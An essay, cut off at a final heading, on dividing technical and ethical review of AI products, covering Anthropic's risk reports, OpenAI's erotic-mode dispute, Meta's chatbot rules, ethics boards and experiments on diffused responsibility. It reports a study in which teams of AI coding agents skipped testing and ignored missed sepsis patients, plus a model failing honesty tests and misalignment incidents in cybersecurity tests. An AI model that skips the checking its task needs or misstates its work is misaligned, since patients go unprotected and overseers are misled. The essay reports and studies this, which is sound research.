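Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August. Since 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing the reviewers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the trust had not requested a review of the August report. Zvi thought the trust should at least request one next time.

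Without such a request, the policy requires outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust judges that the public report leaves out information essential to assessing the risk. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's judgement on this technical question therefore helps determine whether an outsider must check its work.

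Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Since May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August report said that Anthropic's models might significantly help people trying to make these weapons but did not meet the new threshold.

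The change may have been sensible. Anthropic said the new wording matched the danger more closely, and a threshold that almost any good chemistry assistant would cross is not very useful. But a reviewer whose job is to compare the models with the current threshold would have no reason to object before or after the change. Zvi worried that the new definition covered only one way AI could help. He accepted that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but argued that they should need much stronger reasons than they do now, particularly when a model is about to cross a threshold.

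The August report raised Anthropic's rating for another danger, misaligned AI in important settings, from very low to low. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, and senior staff had disagreed about the decision. An outside reviewer could have told Anthropic whether its arguments were sound, but deciding how much caution to add in case they contained an unknown mistake was partly a value judgement, which Anthropic at least made openly.

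One serious error in the February report was purely factual. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the records and found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that other problems of the same kind were more likely to exist.

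In February, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a possible source of risk. METR did not review the sections on weapons, so we cannot tell from its review whether an outsider would have caught the omission. An ethics board would probably have missed it, since the fault lay in a technical setting that also turned off the logs. Somebody needed to check where the filters were running, which a reviewer cannot do by reading a safety case.

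### Would a wider remit have helped?

METR's narrow task made its criticism unusually precise. METR could tell readers that the survey was weak and that one answer was missing, but that the conclusion was still correct. If Anthropic had asked only whether releasing Opus 4.6 was acceptable, METR might well have said yes, and its objections to the survey would have looked minor. Anthropic could also act on these objections directly, by correcting the count and asking better questions next time.

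A company may also be more willing to show private documents to an organisation that will check its reasoning than to one that will judge whether the company should exist. And METR's findings are useful to people with very different values. Someone who thinks Anthropic should stop building frontier models and someone who thinks it should move faster can both accept that a box labelled "<50%" provides little reassurance.

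METR also questioned Anthropic's capability threshold. It asked whether full automation was the right danger to look for, and whether AI research was a good indicator for other fields. These were factual questions about whether the threshold matched the risk it was supposed to detect. A stricter compliance remit, limited to whether Opus 4.6 met the threshold, would have ruled them out.

Nobody outside Anthropic had the job of asking whether a "very low" risk of a global catastrophe was low enough. Anthropic asked this itself and published an answer, but the company depended on that answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, and readers who trusted its review could easily have thought it also agreed that the risk was acceptable, which METR never said.

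Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation. Legislators have a better claim than METR to decide how much risk the public should bear, but they would need to know what risk they were accepting. METR could help them decide by rating the cost-benefit conclusion for rigour and information, as it did the other claims, and by pointing out that "very low" has no number attached.

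## What can company ethics boards see, and what can they stop?

Some companies ask an ethics board to judge whether a risk is acceptable, which was not part of METR's task at Anthropic. The value of the board's answer depends partly on the evidence the company shows the board, and the answer's effect depends on what the company must do if the board says no.

The table compares four groups of reviewers. Two worked on Meta's products, one advises OpenAI, and one advised Axon, a US company that sells Tasers and body cameras to police.

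| Reviewers | Remit | Technical evidence | Power to block | What happened | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's well-being council | Advise on healthy use of AI | Company briefings | None | Opposed erotic chat; OpenAI pressed on, then shelved it | Overruled advice |
| Staff who approved Meta's chatbot rules | Approve the rules | Unknown, but engineers took part | Probably some, through sign-off | Approved romantic talk with children | Bad judgement or careless approval |
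| Axon's AI ethics board | Advise on police technology | About a year of discussion of a small pilot | None | Voted against Taser drones; Axon announced a bigger plan | Overruled advice |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Rule on posts and recommend policies | Meta's answers to its questions | Binding on individual posts | Could not get answers about ranking and design | Unasked question |

### OpenAI's well-being council

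OpenAI announced its council in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members advise the company, ask questions and help define what healthy interactions with AI should look like. They include specialists in child development, mental health and human-computer interaction. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions. A separate group of clinicians helps test how ChatGPT responds in real situations.

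The council's members have had some influence over how OpenAI builds its products. Before the council formally existed, the company asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their comments shaped the tone of those messages. Members also reviewed a family guide to teenagers' use of AI, according to Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities*. None of this advice required OpenAI to give up a product it wanted.

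The council faced a harder test over erotic chat. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, surprised his own staff by announcing on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, the members unanimously objected, although the company had already told them it intended to go ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They thought that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would inevitably gain access to the erotic content. One member pointed to people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

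A company may have good reasons to reject unanimous advice. Erotica is legal for adults in many countries. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", and the council was not elected either. Experts chosen for their interest in mental health will naturally give a lot of weight to dependence, and perhaps less to the freedom of adults who would use the feature without trouble. These reasons support leaving the final decision to someone else more strongly than they support consulting the experts after it is made.

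### The 12% error rate

OpenAI planned to use software that predicts a user's age to keep children out of ChatGPT's erotic chats. At one stage of testing, the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*. OpenAI estimated internally that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. If the same error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors could have opened erotic chats without trying to deceive anyone.

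The council may never have seen this figure. The Decoder, NDTV and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* all relay both the council's warning and the error rate, but none reports that OpenAI gave the council the number. They also do not date the test, so the result may have come after the January meeting. The council's prediction that children would get around the protections did not depend on the figure.

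The figure would still have been useful. A stricter cutoff in an age predictor lets in fewer children but mistakes more adults for children. If OpenAI could reduce the 12% to 4% by wrongly restricting another 5% of adults, then with 100 million minors and 800 million adults, it would keep out 8 million more minors and restrict 40 million more adults, who might then have to prove their age. Someone has to decide whether protecting one child is worth inconveniencing five adults. The council's members were well qualified to help, but they could hardly do so without the numbers.

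OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Even if both statements are true, they don't settle whether the system was good enough for this purpose. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published that January, described using age prediction to apply extra safeguards to teenagers' accounts. A predictor that misses 12% of teenagers is an improvement if the alternative is relying on what people enter when they sign up, but it may be far too weak to guard a feature that teenagers should never see. Jeffrey's polio vaccine example illustrates the same point.

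If OpenAI did have the figure in January and kept it from the council, that was a lost finding, but withholding it probably made little difference to the result. The council had already objected unanimously, and the executives who rejected its advice could get the number from their own engineers. The January decision was therefore mainly a case of overruled advice.

### Why OpenAI shelved the feature

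OpenAI postponed the launch in early March 2026, and later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. The council's objection was only one of several reasons. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), engineers struggled to train models to write erotica reliably after years of training them to avoid it. When they used data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the work was related to the company's mission, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with little upside.

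heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. That would leave the council with a supporting part at most. Its arguments may have reached the investors and employees indirectly, since the warnings became public about ten days before the company shelved the feature, but the timing alone can't show that they changed anyone's mind.

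OpenAI said it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. This at least responded to the council's fears, though OpenAI did not concede the principle. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

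The same month, OpenAI called off the October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). A failed test can evidently stop a launch at OpenAI. The company arguably favored numbers over judgment when it put user ratings ahead of its testers' unease about GPT-4o, but no account suggests that the age predictor's 12% triggered an automatic halt. Both numbers and advice need an acceptance threshold before they can serve as release criteria. For example, OpenAI could have promised in advance not to launch a feature for adults if three-quarters of the council objected.

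Outside advisers, such as professors on an advisory council, have less to lose by objecting than employees do. OpenAI dismissed its head of product policy soon after she raised concerns about the erotica plan, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax*. The company says her departure was unrelated to her objections and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she calls false. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, other employees could easily conclude from the timing that objecting might put their jobs at risk.

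### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters revealed the contents of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters story as carried by Global News, quotes a rule that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another rule allowed chatbots to praise a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

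Harmful rules can get through even when technical and normative reviewers approve the same text. The document recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. The rules stated in plain English what a chatbot could say to a child, and contained no subtle metric that an ethicist might have misunderstood.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that such conversations with children should never have been allowed. He said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibited content that sexualises children, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta removed the examples after Reuters asked about them, but left in other passages that Reuters had questioned. It declined to share the new version.

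Meta's explanation does not establish how the chief ethicist came to approve the rules. The ethicist may not have read every example in the 200 pages, or someone may have added the examples after the approval. The ethicist may also have objected and been overruled, or read the examples and found them tolerable. The standards were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to the document, so the approvers could have thought of them as outer limits that chatbots would seldom reach. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, US senator Edward Markey (2025) asked how the company added examples to the document and who approved them.

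If the examples arrived after the approval, nobody responsible for ethics reviewed them, and a rule requiring fresh approval for changes might have prevented the problem. If the chief ethicist read and accepted them, the case does not fit any of the four kinds of failure, because the right person considered the right question and reached a terrible answer. Neither joining the two reviews nor separating them protects against that kind of error.

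Further down, the work was still divided. Contractors who rated chatbot replies against these standards judged only whether the replies complied. A contractor who thought it wrong for a chatbot to flirt with a 12-year-old would have had to mark the reply as acceptable or break the instructions. Markey also asked whether Meta's red teams used the document. If they did, a tester could have watched a chatbot romance a child and recorded no failure. The bad rule came from the people at the top, but giving everyone else a narrow remit would have removed several chances to catch it.

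Meta's long experience of moderating users' posts may also have influenced the rules. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. A reviewer used to deciding whether to remove users' posts could set too low a standard for what the company's own software produces.

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports on a separate disagreement at Meta, described in internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against the company. According to the filing, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy had also written that offering adults romantic AI characters who were minors was not "advisable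 or defensible", according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*.

The filing's evidence about Zuckerberg's views is second-hand, because he wrote none of the disclosed messages and his colleagues supplied the accounts. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* describes him as opposed to explicit conversations with minors but also, allegedly, to parental controls for the chatbots. Meta called the state's portrayal inaccurate and selective, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. A jury found against Meta in March 2026, as Ortutay and Huamani (2026) reported in *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg’s social media products are harmful for children*, but the trial concerned the safety of its social media platforms more generally and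 did not establish who made which decisions about chatbots.

If the filing is accurate, the safety staff's advice was overruled. They knew what the chatbots could do and thought it unacceptable, so they had already combined the technical and normative questions, but they lacked the power to insist on their advice.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018, with members from law, computer science, civil rights work and policing. The board could only advise, but for a while its advice influenced the company. In 2019 it recommended that Axon keep facial recognition off its body cameras, and Axon agreed. The board argued that the technology was not reliable enough to use ethically, partly because its accuracy varied across racial groups. The board knew enough about the technology to connect its error rates with a judgement about who the errors would harm.

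The board later spent about a year reviewing a proposal for a small pilot in which police would use Taser-armed drones only where they might otherwise fire a gun. In the spring of 2022 it voted 8–4 against the pilot. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they had also been working out which controls a responsible pilot would need.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones that could be installed in schools and other public places and linked to networks of cameras. This plan was much broader than the one the board had rejected. Nine of the 12 members resigned within days, saying they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner, and the company paused the project.

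Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said he had meant to start a public conversation. He regretted that board members had left before the company could address their technical questions. His complaint is weaker because Axon announced the school plan without first submitting it to them. The board had studied drones used by police officers facing an armed suspect, and its findings included little about a camera-equipped device that would stay in a school corridor for years.

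Axon overruled the board's advice on the pilot and bypassed the board on the schools plan. A technical panel would not have helped with either problem, because the board had neither a veto nor a right to see plans before the public did. The resignations may have achieved more than the vote, since the project stopped only after they became likely. But members who resign can no longer comment on the company's next product.

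That product included facial recognition. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that could recognise faces from a watch list of about 7,000 people. Around 50 officers took part. Barry Friedman, the ethics board's former chair, told the Associated Press he worried that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. Axon described the trial as early field research and said the technology had become more accurate.

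Better accuracy is a fair reason to reconsider the 2019 recommendation, which rested partly on the technology's unreliability at the time. But someone has to decide whether accuracy has improved enough, and for which groups of people. Axon had set up another advisory council by then, but most of the people who made the original judgement had left. When a board bases a recommendation on an error rate, it should ideally state the rate at which the recommendation lapses. Otherwise the company can decide when the objection no longer applies.

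### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has the binding power that the others lacked, but over a much narrower subject. It began hearing cases in 2020. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can refer difficult cases. If the board orders Meta to restore or delete a post, Meta must comply unless that would break the law. Meta pays for the board through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome ruling.

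The board can also question the rules through recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly but need not accept. In February 2024 it used both powers in a case about a real video of President Biden, which someone had edited to make an innocent gesture towards his granddaughter look indecent. Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they hadn't said. The board ruled that the post did not break the policy and could stay up, but also called the policy incoherent and recommended a broader one. Meta announced wider labelling of altered media two months later.

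On this occasion, the board answered the compliance question and challenged the standard in the same decision. Only the answer about compliance was binding.

The Oversight Board has a much narrower view of Meta's technology. When Facebook suspended Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the board asked the company 46 questions about the case. Facebook declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. The unanswered questions included how Facebook's news feed and other features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, and whether the company had studied the effect of those design choices. Facebook argued that some of the information was not reasonably necessary for a decision about his account.

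That was defensible if the only question was whether Trump had broken the rules, but much less so if the question was how Facebook had contributed to the violence. A false claim of electoral fraud does more harm when software shows it to 50 million people than when it reaches 50. The board could order Facebook to restore an account but could only recommend that the company investigate its own design. The central question of Facebook's role went unasked because the only outside body with binding power had no authority over ranking.

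The gap in the Trump case came first from missing access, but even with a full answer, the board would have needed people who could interpret it. A board of lawyers, journalists and former politicians might learn from Meta's engineers that a ranking change had increased "meaningful interactions" by 3% and not know whether that was good. Technical staff could tell the board which posts had gained from the change.

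Meta can also change its rules without the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the US and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for not showing publicly that it had first examined their effects on human rights. The board could still judge posts under the new rules, but it could not restore the old rules.

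Meta's Oversight Board is poorly placed to review AI products. It has ruled on AI-generated images that people posted, including fake sexual images of two female public figures. But its cases begin with content on Meta's platforms and it does not review private messages, so a child's conversation with a Meta chatbot would not normally reach it. The board was also not among the approvers named in Meta's chatbot standards.

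An AI company could give an outside board binding power over its chatbot's replies, but this might prevent less harm than the same power over social media posts. Deleting a harmful post can stop other people from seeing it, while a chatbot's harmful reply has usually done its harm once one person has read it, and the model may produce a similar reply for someone else a minute later. Meta's Oversight Board decided only a few hundred cases in its first five years, and a popular chatbot can produce that many replies in a fraction of a second.

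A board for chatbots would need authority over the instructions, training and tests that shape millions of replies at once. It would need to be able to see failure rates, ask for new tests and delay a launch until it had the results. Companies have reasons to resist this, including the risk of leaks and the cost of waiting, and outsiders who delay a useful product do not bear the losses themselves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can instead choose company directors, but that is a slow way to stop a particular release.

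## Does dividing a decision make people take less responsibility for it?

Susan Fiske accepted the Facebook paper partly because she thought Cornell's review board had already approved the study. She might have examined its ethics more closely if nobody else had been responsible for them, but a case history can't settle that, because nobody can rerun the decision with her as the only reviewer. Researchers can come closer to an answer by randomly assigning some people to decide alone and others to share a decision, then comparing what they do.

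### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. Most people chose the equal split, according to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. In another version, participants could find out for free how their choice would affect the stranger, or decide without knowing. Many chose not to find out, and fair choices became less common. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who had shared equally did so mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

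Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment with a double-blind design and controls for other explanations, and confirmed the result.

A launch manager who asks only for the chatbot's overall failure rate is in a similar position to these participants. He could read the six bad replies in a few minutes, but then he would have to decide what to do about the eating disorders. If the report template leaves the replies out, the board members know just as little, but they didn't choose not to know, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

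### Relying on someone else to object

Dana and colleagues also had pairs of participants choose at the same time. The stranger received $1 only if both of them picked the selfish option, so either one could guarantee a fair result. Each person was much more likely to choose selfishly than someone deciding alone.

Adding a second person can reduce the risk of harm even if each person becomes less likely to object. Suppose a lone reviewer would object to a dangerous product 70% of the time. A second reviewer with the same powers joins, and each now objects only 50% of the time. If they decide independently, at least one will object 75% of the time, a slight improvement. But if each objects only 40% of the time, the figure falls to 64%.

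*When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2022) tested this idea with a laboratory experiment and data from field experiments on bystanders. A person alone is more likely than a group to produce a good outcome when most people are willing to make a sacrifice to do the right thing, but the group does better when most people are unwilling. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* similarly found that people gave less often when others could also give, but the recipients ended up with more.

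Two reviewers can make up for each other's carelessness only if both can object to the same problem. When testers check compliance and a board judges the policy, each may take less care because the other exists, but neither can do the other's job.

### Delegation and blame

In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. One explanation is that participants felt less responsible for an agent's choice, while the agents felt they were only carrying out orders. But participants who wanted to keep more money could also have hired the agents who gave least away. A company that picks its own auditors could likewise choose lenient ones,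 whether or not anyone feels less responsible.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured whom people blame for a delegated decision. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points (worth about $2.40 each) equally, or keep 9, give 9 to the second player and leave 1 each for the other two. She could also hand the choice to the second player, who could not refuse it. One of the remaining players could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

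In the main version, with 144 participants, a first player who chose the unequal division herself lost 4.27 points on average. If she delegated and the second player made the same choice, she lost 1.31 and he lost 3.96. The two players' combined loss was about five points in both cases, so delegation shifted blame to the second player without reducing the total.

First players seem to have anticipated this. When the others could punish them, 56% delegated, compared with 17% in a version without punishment. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Players could also shift some blame to chance. Those who let a die decide lost 2.98 points if it produced the unequal division, compared with 4.64 if they chose that division themselves.

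But delegation barely changed how the groups divided the points. With punishment possible, 61% of groups ended with an equal division when the first player could delegate, and 63% when she could not. The experiment's purpose was to measure blame, and a comparison of 36 groups with 32 could easily miss a moderate difference. Still, people who avoid blame do not necessarily cause more harm.

These results support the long-standing worry that officials would use an outside panel's risk estimate to avoid responsibility for their decisions. The comparison is imperfect, because the second player made the whole decision, while a panel only estimates the risk.

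### When no single choice is decisive

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) studied people whose own choice might make no difference. They offered 252 participants, mostly students in Bonn, €10 each to let healthy mice die. Participants learned afterwards that the laboratory that bred the mice would have killed them all if the experiment had not taken place.

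Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice would die if even one member took the money, and 58.6% of them took it. A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. Among participants who decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled a joint donation of €120, 58.3% kept the money.

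Every mouse in the groups died, mostly because mice were spared only if all eight members of a group refused the money. Even if people had chosen as they did alone, fewer than 1% of groups would have refused unanimously. A process that goes ahead unless everyone objects is therefore dangerous even when people take as much responsibility as they would alone.

Another 240 people made the charity decision one after another, knowing what earlier members of their group had chosen. Among those who went first, 43.3% kept the money, which was not significantly different from the 39.7% among people who decided alone, though with only 30 first movers the comparison was not very sensitive. Once someone had cancelled the donation, almost everyone who followed kept the money too. When the same groups played again, 76.7% of the first movers kept it, perhaps because most had learned that turning the money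 down had achieved nothing.

Participants who thought their choice was less likely to matter were more likely to take the money. They may have cared about the mice as much as anyone else, since giving up €10 saves no mouse if someone else will take the money anyway. The same could be true of a tester who stays quiet because she expects the launch to go ahead whatever she says. Reminding her of her responsibilities would probably help less than giving her the power to delay the launch.

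### Developers who leave harms to others

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) looked for similar attitudes among people who build AI. They interviewed 27 practitioners from companies, universities and open source projects on four continents. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but usually thought dealing with the harm was someone else's job. Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that developers can work on one part without knowing the details of the rest.

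One engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation believed that the client who deployed the service was responsible for any bias. A technical lead who made virtual reality software for defence companies said that having programme managers deal with the users let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". A user experience researcher who talked to customers thought he might have something to add to ethics assessments, but software engineers often filled them in and it was not his role. NeurIPS similarly relies on technical reviewers to flag ethical problems, which they do inconsistently.

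Some participants did look beyond their own part of the work. A team developing a body scanner discussed how users might have a bad experience and scanned one another to find out. An engineer on another team inspected videos from a client that wanted to track garment workers, and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept putting the project off until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person to look at the footage, in which case a stricter division of labour could have prevented anyone from objecting.

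Two other studies report similar attitudes. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that the developers it studied left the main responsibility to users and ignored their systems' possible social and emotional effects, which would include a teenager's attachment to a chatbot. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) analysed another 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI specialists. It describes accountability becoming diluted within and between organisations, and people who are formally responsible but have no authority to intervene.

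Interviews cannot show that dividing the work caused any of this, because none of these studies compared the participants with similar developers who handled a whole product themselves. Some participants may also have judged their position correctly, since a programmer who gives away a general-purpose software library has little control over what strangers do with it.

### Teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that the interviews lack, though with AI agents instead of people. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis,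 so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model and unable to message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's, equivalent to missing another 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

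Another model then read the transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had noticed.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also failed, as did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software.

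The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, using results from all five models. The last column gives an estimate of how much of that advantage remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Advantage over ordinary team (percentage points) | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
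| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Those three behaviours account for most of the advantage of both the single agent and the safety lead. The document hardly affected those behaviours, and seems to have helped by making the agents more cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues note that they did not assign the behaviours at random, so the estimates do not prove that less checking caused the worse results. The model reading the transcripts also knew how each run had ended. It had to support each finding with a quotation, which limits hindsight bias but may not remove it.

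The pattern was weaker in two other tasks. When agents built a news recommender, teams scored three points lower on avoiding misinformation with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points lower with the other models. Differences in checking and fixing consistently explained part of that gap for only one model. In the third task, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team produced more ethical proposals than a single agent did. The lead was a separate normative reviewer, so separating the two kinds of review does not have to weaken oversight if the reviewer has enough power.

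Organisations have good reason to try a named safety lead with human reviewers too. Naming one takes little effort, and the failure of general appeals to responsibility is a useful warning. But we can infer almost nothing about the size of the effect in people from its size in AI teams. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, so an AI coder that ignores a flaw in another agent's work may be doing as it was told. It also has no career to protect or colleague to offend. Human coders might mention the flaw informally, even if their manager had given them no official way to report it. All five models came from Anthropic, so even other companies' AI agents might behave differently.

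### The distance from real reviews

None of these experiments tested the split between technical and normative review. In Zurich the second player took over the entire decision, in Bonn all eight people faced the same choice, and the AI coders worked on different parts of one program. Dana and colleagues came closest, because they separated knowledge of the harm from the choice that caused it. But their participants could get that knowledge without effort, while a board may need weeks of testing and someone to explain the results.

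The stakes in the experiments on people were also small. Most participants were dealing with strangers, often over about €10. A professional reviewer has a reputation and sometimes legal duties, which may make her more careful than a student in an experiment. She may also have a manager who wants to launch next week, a kind of pressure these experiments did not include.

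## Does joining the two reviews close the gaps?

None of those experiments compared joint review with separate technical and normative review, so the best evidence comes from organisations that have tried to combine the two. Stanford University tried this through research funding, and a British police force used a single committee.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Since 2020, AI researchers seeking grants from a large institute at Stanford have had to explain how their work might harm society. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *ESR*. Applicants submit a short two-part statement with their proposal. They first describe the most serious risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then say what principles would reduce those risks and how their design follows them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended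 to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

The institute first reviews proposals for scientific merit, then passes the ones it wants to fund to a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and history. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows the field and one who brings a different perspective. They either clear the project or ask the researchers to respond. The institute makes the final decision but releases no money until this process ends.

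The panel considers the kind of harm the Common Rule tells US review boards to leave out. It can also catch hidden value judgements before anyone builds them into a system. One team proposed AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the software might do this most efficiently by focusing on students likely to stay anyway and neglecting those likely to drop out, who are often poorer. A merit reviewer who asked only whether the method would raise average engagement could easily have approved it. The researchers agreed to test the system with diverse groups and to work with experts in educational equity.

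Other remedies were weaker. A team that wanted to detect stress at work promised to explain the importance of its privacy features in every paper about the project. The panel accepted this, but an employer who wants to monitor anxious staff can ignore the explanation.

In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals. It asked for further work on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported every project, though at least one panellist had wanted to veto several. For 26 of the 35 small grants, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. That is good evidence for having a second reader, particularly since *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* reports that researchers generally do poorly at spotting ethical issues in their own work.

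It is harder to tell how much the research changed. In a survey of the small-grant holders, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, but researchers from only 23 of the 35 projects answered. If the process had no influence on the other 12, the share would be about 38%. In interviews covering 15 projects, only four people could name a specific change, although one of them had reconsidered the project's research question. Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of the researchers' habits before the review, and a few researchers had applied for the grants partly because of the review. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with the hardest part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

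By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that funds them. One team building software to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The researchers consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily returned to the panel, which began developing a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

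This is encouraging, but the evidence still comes largely from the people who run the process and the researchers who went through it. Stanford's McCoy Ethics Center has described the evaluation as ongoing and cited interviews with researchers as promising early results. Research on conferences has a similar gap. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not consider whether ethics reviews shape research. Stanford could learn more by sending a random half of its small grants through the panel and asking outsiders to compare the projects a year later, without telling them which ones the panel had reviewed.

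### The West Midlands data ethics committee
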